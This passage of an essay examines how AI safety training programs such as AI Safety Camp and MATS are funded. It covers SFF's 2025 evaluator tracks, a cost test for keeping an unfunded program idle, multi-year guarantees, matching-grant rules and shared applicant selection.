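The camp's result in SFF's 2025 round gives this view some support, because its award depended on who was evaluating it. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows how evaluators in three tracks divided the money. The six in the main track recommended nothing for the camp, while the three in the "freedom" track recommended $200,000. MATS received $289,000, all from the main track. A zero is not necessarily a rejection, because evaluators rate the value of each additional dollar and may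 leave a program to others who are already supporting it.

The three evaluators on SFF's freedom track included the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose praise AI Safety Camp quotes in its appeals, and Nell Watson, who wrote on the camp's fundraising page that it had supported her projects over several cohorts. Their familiarity with the camp may have helped them see its value, or may have made it hard for them to judge it impartially. SFF published totals for each track but not for each evaluator.

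Outsiders often have to guess why a funder refused. Some thought Open Philanthropy could not fund the camp because of its leaders' political activities. The Open Philanthropy manager who had evaluated the camp replied that the leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests had not been a factor, but did not say what the reasons were.

New funders have appeared since 2017, but others have left. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Lightcone Commons lets one application reach several donors, who choose which evaluators to trust and split the cost of projects they all want to fund. This saves applicants time, but if the donors trust the same evaluators, a program could lose all of them over one poor rating.

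### When is waiting worth the cost?

AI Safety Camp argued in its 2025 appeal that restarting the camp would cost more than keeping it going, because new people would have to build it up from scratch. But donors would pay to restart it only if funding returned, whereas they have to pay for waiting either way. This suggests a test. Keep a program idle for a year if:

p × (R + L) > c

Donors can compare c, the cost of keeping a program idle for the year, with p × (R + L), the expected loss from closing it. Here p is the chance that funding returns, R is the cost of rebuilding the program, and L is the value lost while people rebuild it. R and L are multiplied by p because they arise only if funding returns.

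The camp's smallest budget paid two organizers $18,000 each, so c is $36,000. The table shows how large R + L must be to justify that.

| Chance that funding returns | R + L must exceed |
|---|---|
| 25% | $144,000 |
| 50% | $72,000 |
| 75% | $48,000 |
| 90% | $40,000 |

Nobody knows p, R or L. The camp has not estimated R, which depends partly on whether the old organizers would help. When Arkose closed, for example, it invited anyone considering a similar project to get in touch, which could make starting again cheaper.

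L depends on how much more an edition is worth than it costs, because donors keep their money when an edition doesn't run. The camp expected to run 25 projects for $61,000, including money left over from earlier editions. Assuming a 50% chance of funding, if that edition was worth exactly $61,000 to donors, L would be zero and R would have to exceed $72,000. If it was worth twice its cost, L would be $61,000 and R would have to exceed only $11,000. The test can't settle the dispute between the camp's supporters and critics, because they disagree about what an edition is worth.

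Even c, the cost of waiting, is uncertain, because the organizers would have supported ten informal projects for their $36,000. The camp's next budget level added 15 projects for $25,000, or about $1,700 each. If each informal project were also worth that much, the net cost of waiting would be about $19,000, and R + L would have to exceed only $39,000 at a 50% chance.

The organizers' other options could instead raise c. If each organizer would otherwise take an AI safety job and do work worth $20,000 more than the salary, waiting would cost $76,000, and R + L would have to exceed $152,000.

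### The chance that funding returns

EA Funds is betting that much more money will arrive soon. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. But p is the chance that enough money reaches one particular program, and more money for the field doesn't guarantee that. AI Safety Camp, for example, was still appealing for small sums after Coefficient Giving had doubled its spending on the field.

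The camp has run every year since 2018, once with unpaid organizers, which might suggest that p is high. Including programs that waited and then closed would lower the estimate, but no one has counted them.

Each year without funding should also make donors less hopeful. Suppose they consider two explanations equally likely. Either funders are short of money, and the program has an 80% chance of getting a grant within a year, or funders think the program is weak, and the chance is 10%. Then p is 45%, and R + L must exceed $80,000. If no grant arrives that year, it becomes much more likely that funders think the program is weak. For the following year, p falls to about 23% and the threshold rises to $158,000.

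A program can thus have a good reason to wait one year but not a second. When organizers ask for money to get through a lean year, they should probably also set a date to close if they haven't found further funding. They should be especially reluctant to postpone that date if similar programs found funding in the meantime.

### Pausing or moving to another organization

An organization with other work loses less by pausing a program. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, will not take fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the program (Future of Life Institute, *Fellowships*). It did not give a lack of money as the reason. The institute presumably still needs grantmaking staff for its other programs, so it should lose little by pausing this one.

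A program can also move to a new host. SPAR was on its fifth round when it and a program for people who build the AI safety field joined Kairos. In 2026, Kairos also took over the Global Challenges Project's workshops. A host can share staff among its programs and give staff other work when a program has no cohort. But the programs then depend on the same organization's finances, and Kairos's $50 million grant covers only two years.

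### Guaranteeing whole cohorts or only the core

Funders can prevent some of these crises by committing money for several cohorts, as Coefficient Giving reportedly did with its two-year grant to MATS. Organizers can then sign mentors and make offers without waiting for another funding decision. But the funder may have money tied up in a program that has stopped being useful.

A cheaper option is to guarantee the core team and decide separately how many participant places to fund. Consider a program that spends $1.2 million a year on staff and offices and $1.8 million on participants. Guaranteeing everything for two years costs $6 million, while guaranteeing only staff and offices costs $2.4 million. If the program is no longer useful after one year, the funder still has $3 million committed under the full guarantee, compared with $1.2 million under the smaller one.

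Past commitments are also one reason full-time grantmakers find it hard to change direction quickly, according to EA Funds. A funder could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what would end the grant, with enough notice for the program to finish the cohort it has already admitted.

MATS's 2023 grant for running costs protected its core this way, whereas AI Safety Camp had money for stipends the following year but none for its organizers. But core funding pays for staff even when there are few participants, and the team may keep running a program mainly because it has the staff to do so.

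### Setting cohort sizes in advance

In its published budgets, AI Safety Camp told donors how many projects it could run at each level of income. Planning this way makes it easier for a program to shrink without closing, but a smaller program may cost more per project. Counting money left over from earlier editions, the camp's ten-project version would have cost $3,600 per project, compared with about $2,400 for the 25-project version.

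The money also has to arrive in time. SFF recommended $200,000 for the camp in 2025, of which $90,000 did not depend on matching donations. The camp had said $70,000 would pay for a third organizer and 35 projects, but the eleventh edition still had two organizers and 27 public projects. SFF had expected to announce its recommendations by the end of September, which left little time to hire someone before the January start. Organizers could avoid this by setting a decision date for each funding level and saving any money that arrives later for the next cohort.

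### Matching grants

Matching grants can make a program less dependent on one donor by helping it find others. Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) propose how much it should give for each dollar they raise (*Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*). SFF gives extra weight to applicants who accept some of their funding this way. In its 2025 round, matching pledges made up about 28% of the total it recommended. It recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, of which $994,000 depended on PIBBSS raising money from other donors.

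This money is difficult to plan around. Programs can claim it only after each quarter ends, and only if they are due at least $10,000 for that quarter. With dollar-for-dollar matching, a program that raised $9,000 in each of two quarters would get nothing, but it would get $18,000 if it raised the same total in one quarter. The pledges are also not legally binding.

The rules can also discourage long commitments. SFF does not match payments from a multi-year pledge that arrive after the program's deadline. Suppose a donor promises $20,000 a year for three years and only the first payment arrives in time. The program would get $20,000 from SFF, a third of what it could have received if the donor had paid all $60,000 at once.

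Matching may add less money to the field as a whole than it appears to. AI Safety Camp told donors that without their donations, SFF would keep the matching money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. A successful match may therefore take money from another program's future grant.

### Sharing the work of selection

Programs could also save money by sharing information about applicants. Iliad (2026), which runs fellowships in mathematics for AI alignment, uses one ten-minute form for its October, November and December cohorts. Separate organizations would find this harder, though they sometimes share mentors. A commenter on Constellation's announcement of its Astra fellowship listed four researchers who were mentoring for both Astra and MATS at about the same time. Someone who applied to work with one of them through both programs could have gone through two selection processes.

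In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow proposed that fellowships write letters for strong applicants they could not admit. Each letter would describe the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain why the fellowship had not made an offer, and have the original application attached. Other programs could then review the applicant faster. But the first program would have to write the letter, and the others would get most of the benefit. The fellow thought only large programs such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship could make this normal practice.

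A common form would save applicants only part of the time they spend applying. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on MATS's application: four on the general form, two on the coding test, 13 on questions for particular research streams, and three on a work test. If another program accepted the same form and coding test, yeedrag would have saved at most six hours there.

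Shared selection could also spread mistakes. Astra and ERA both made offers to yeedrag, whom MATS rejected, and neither would have done so if it had relied on MATS's decision.
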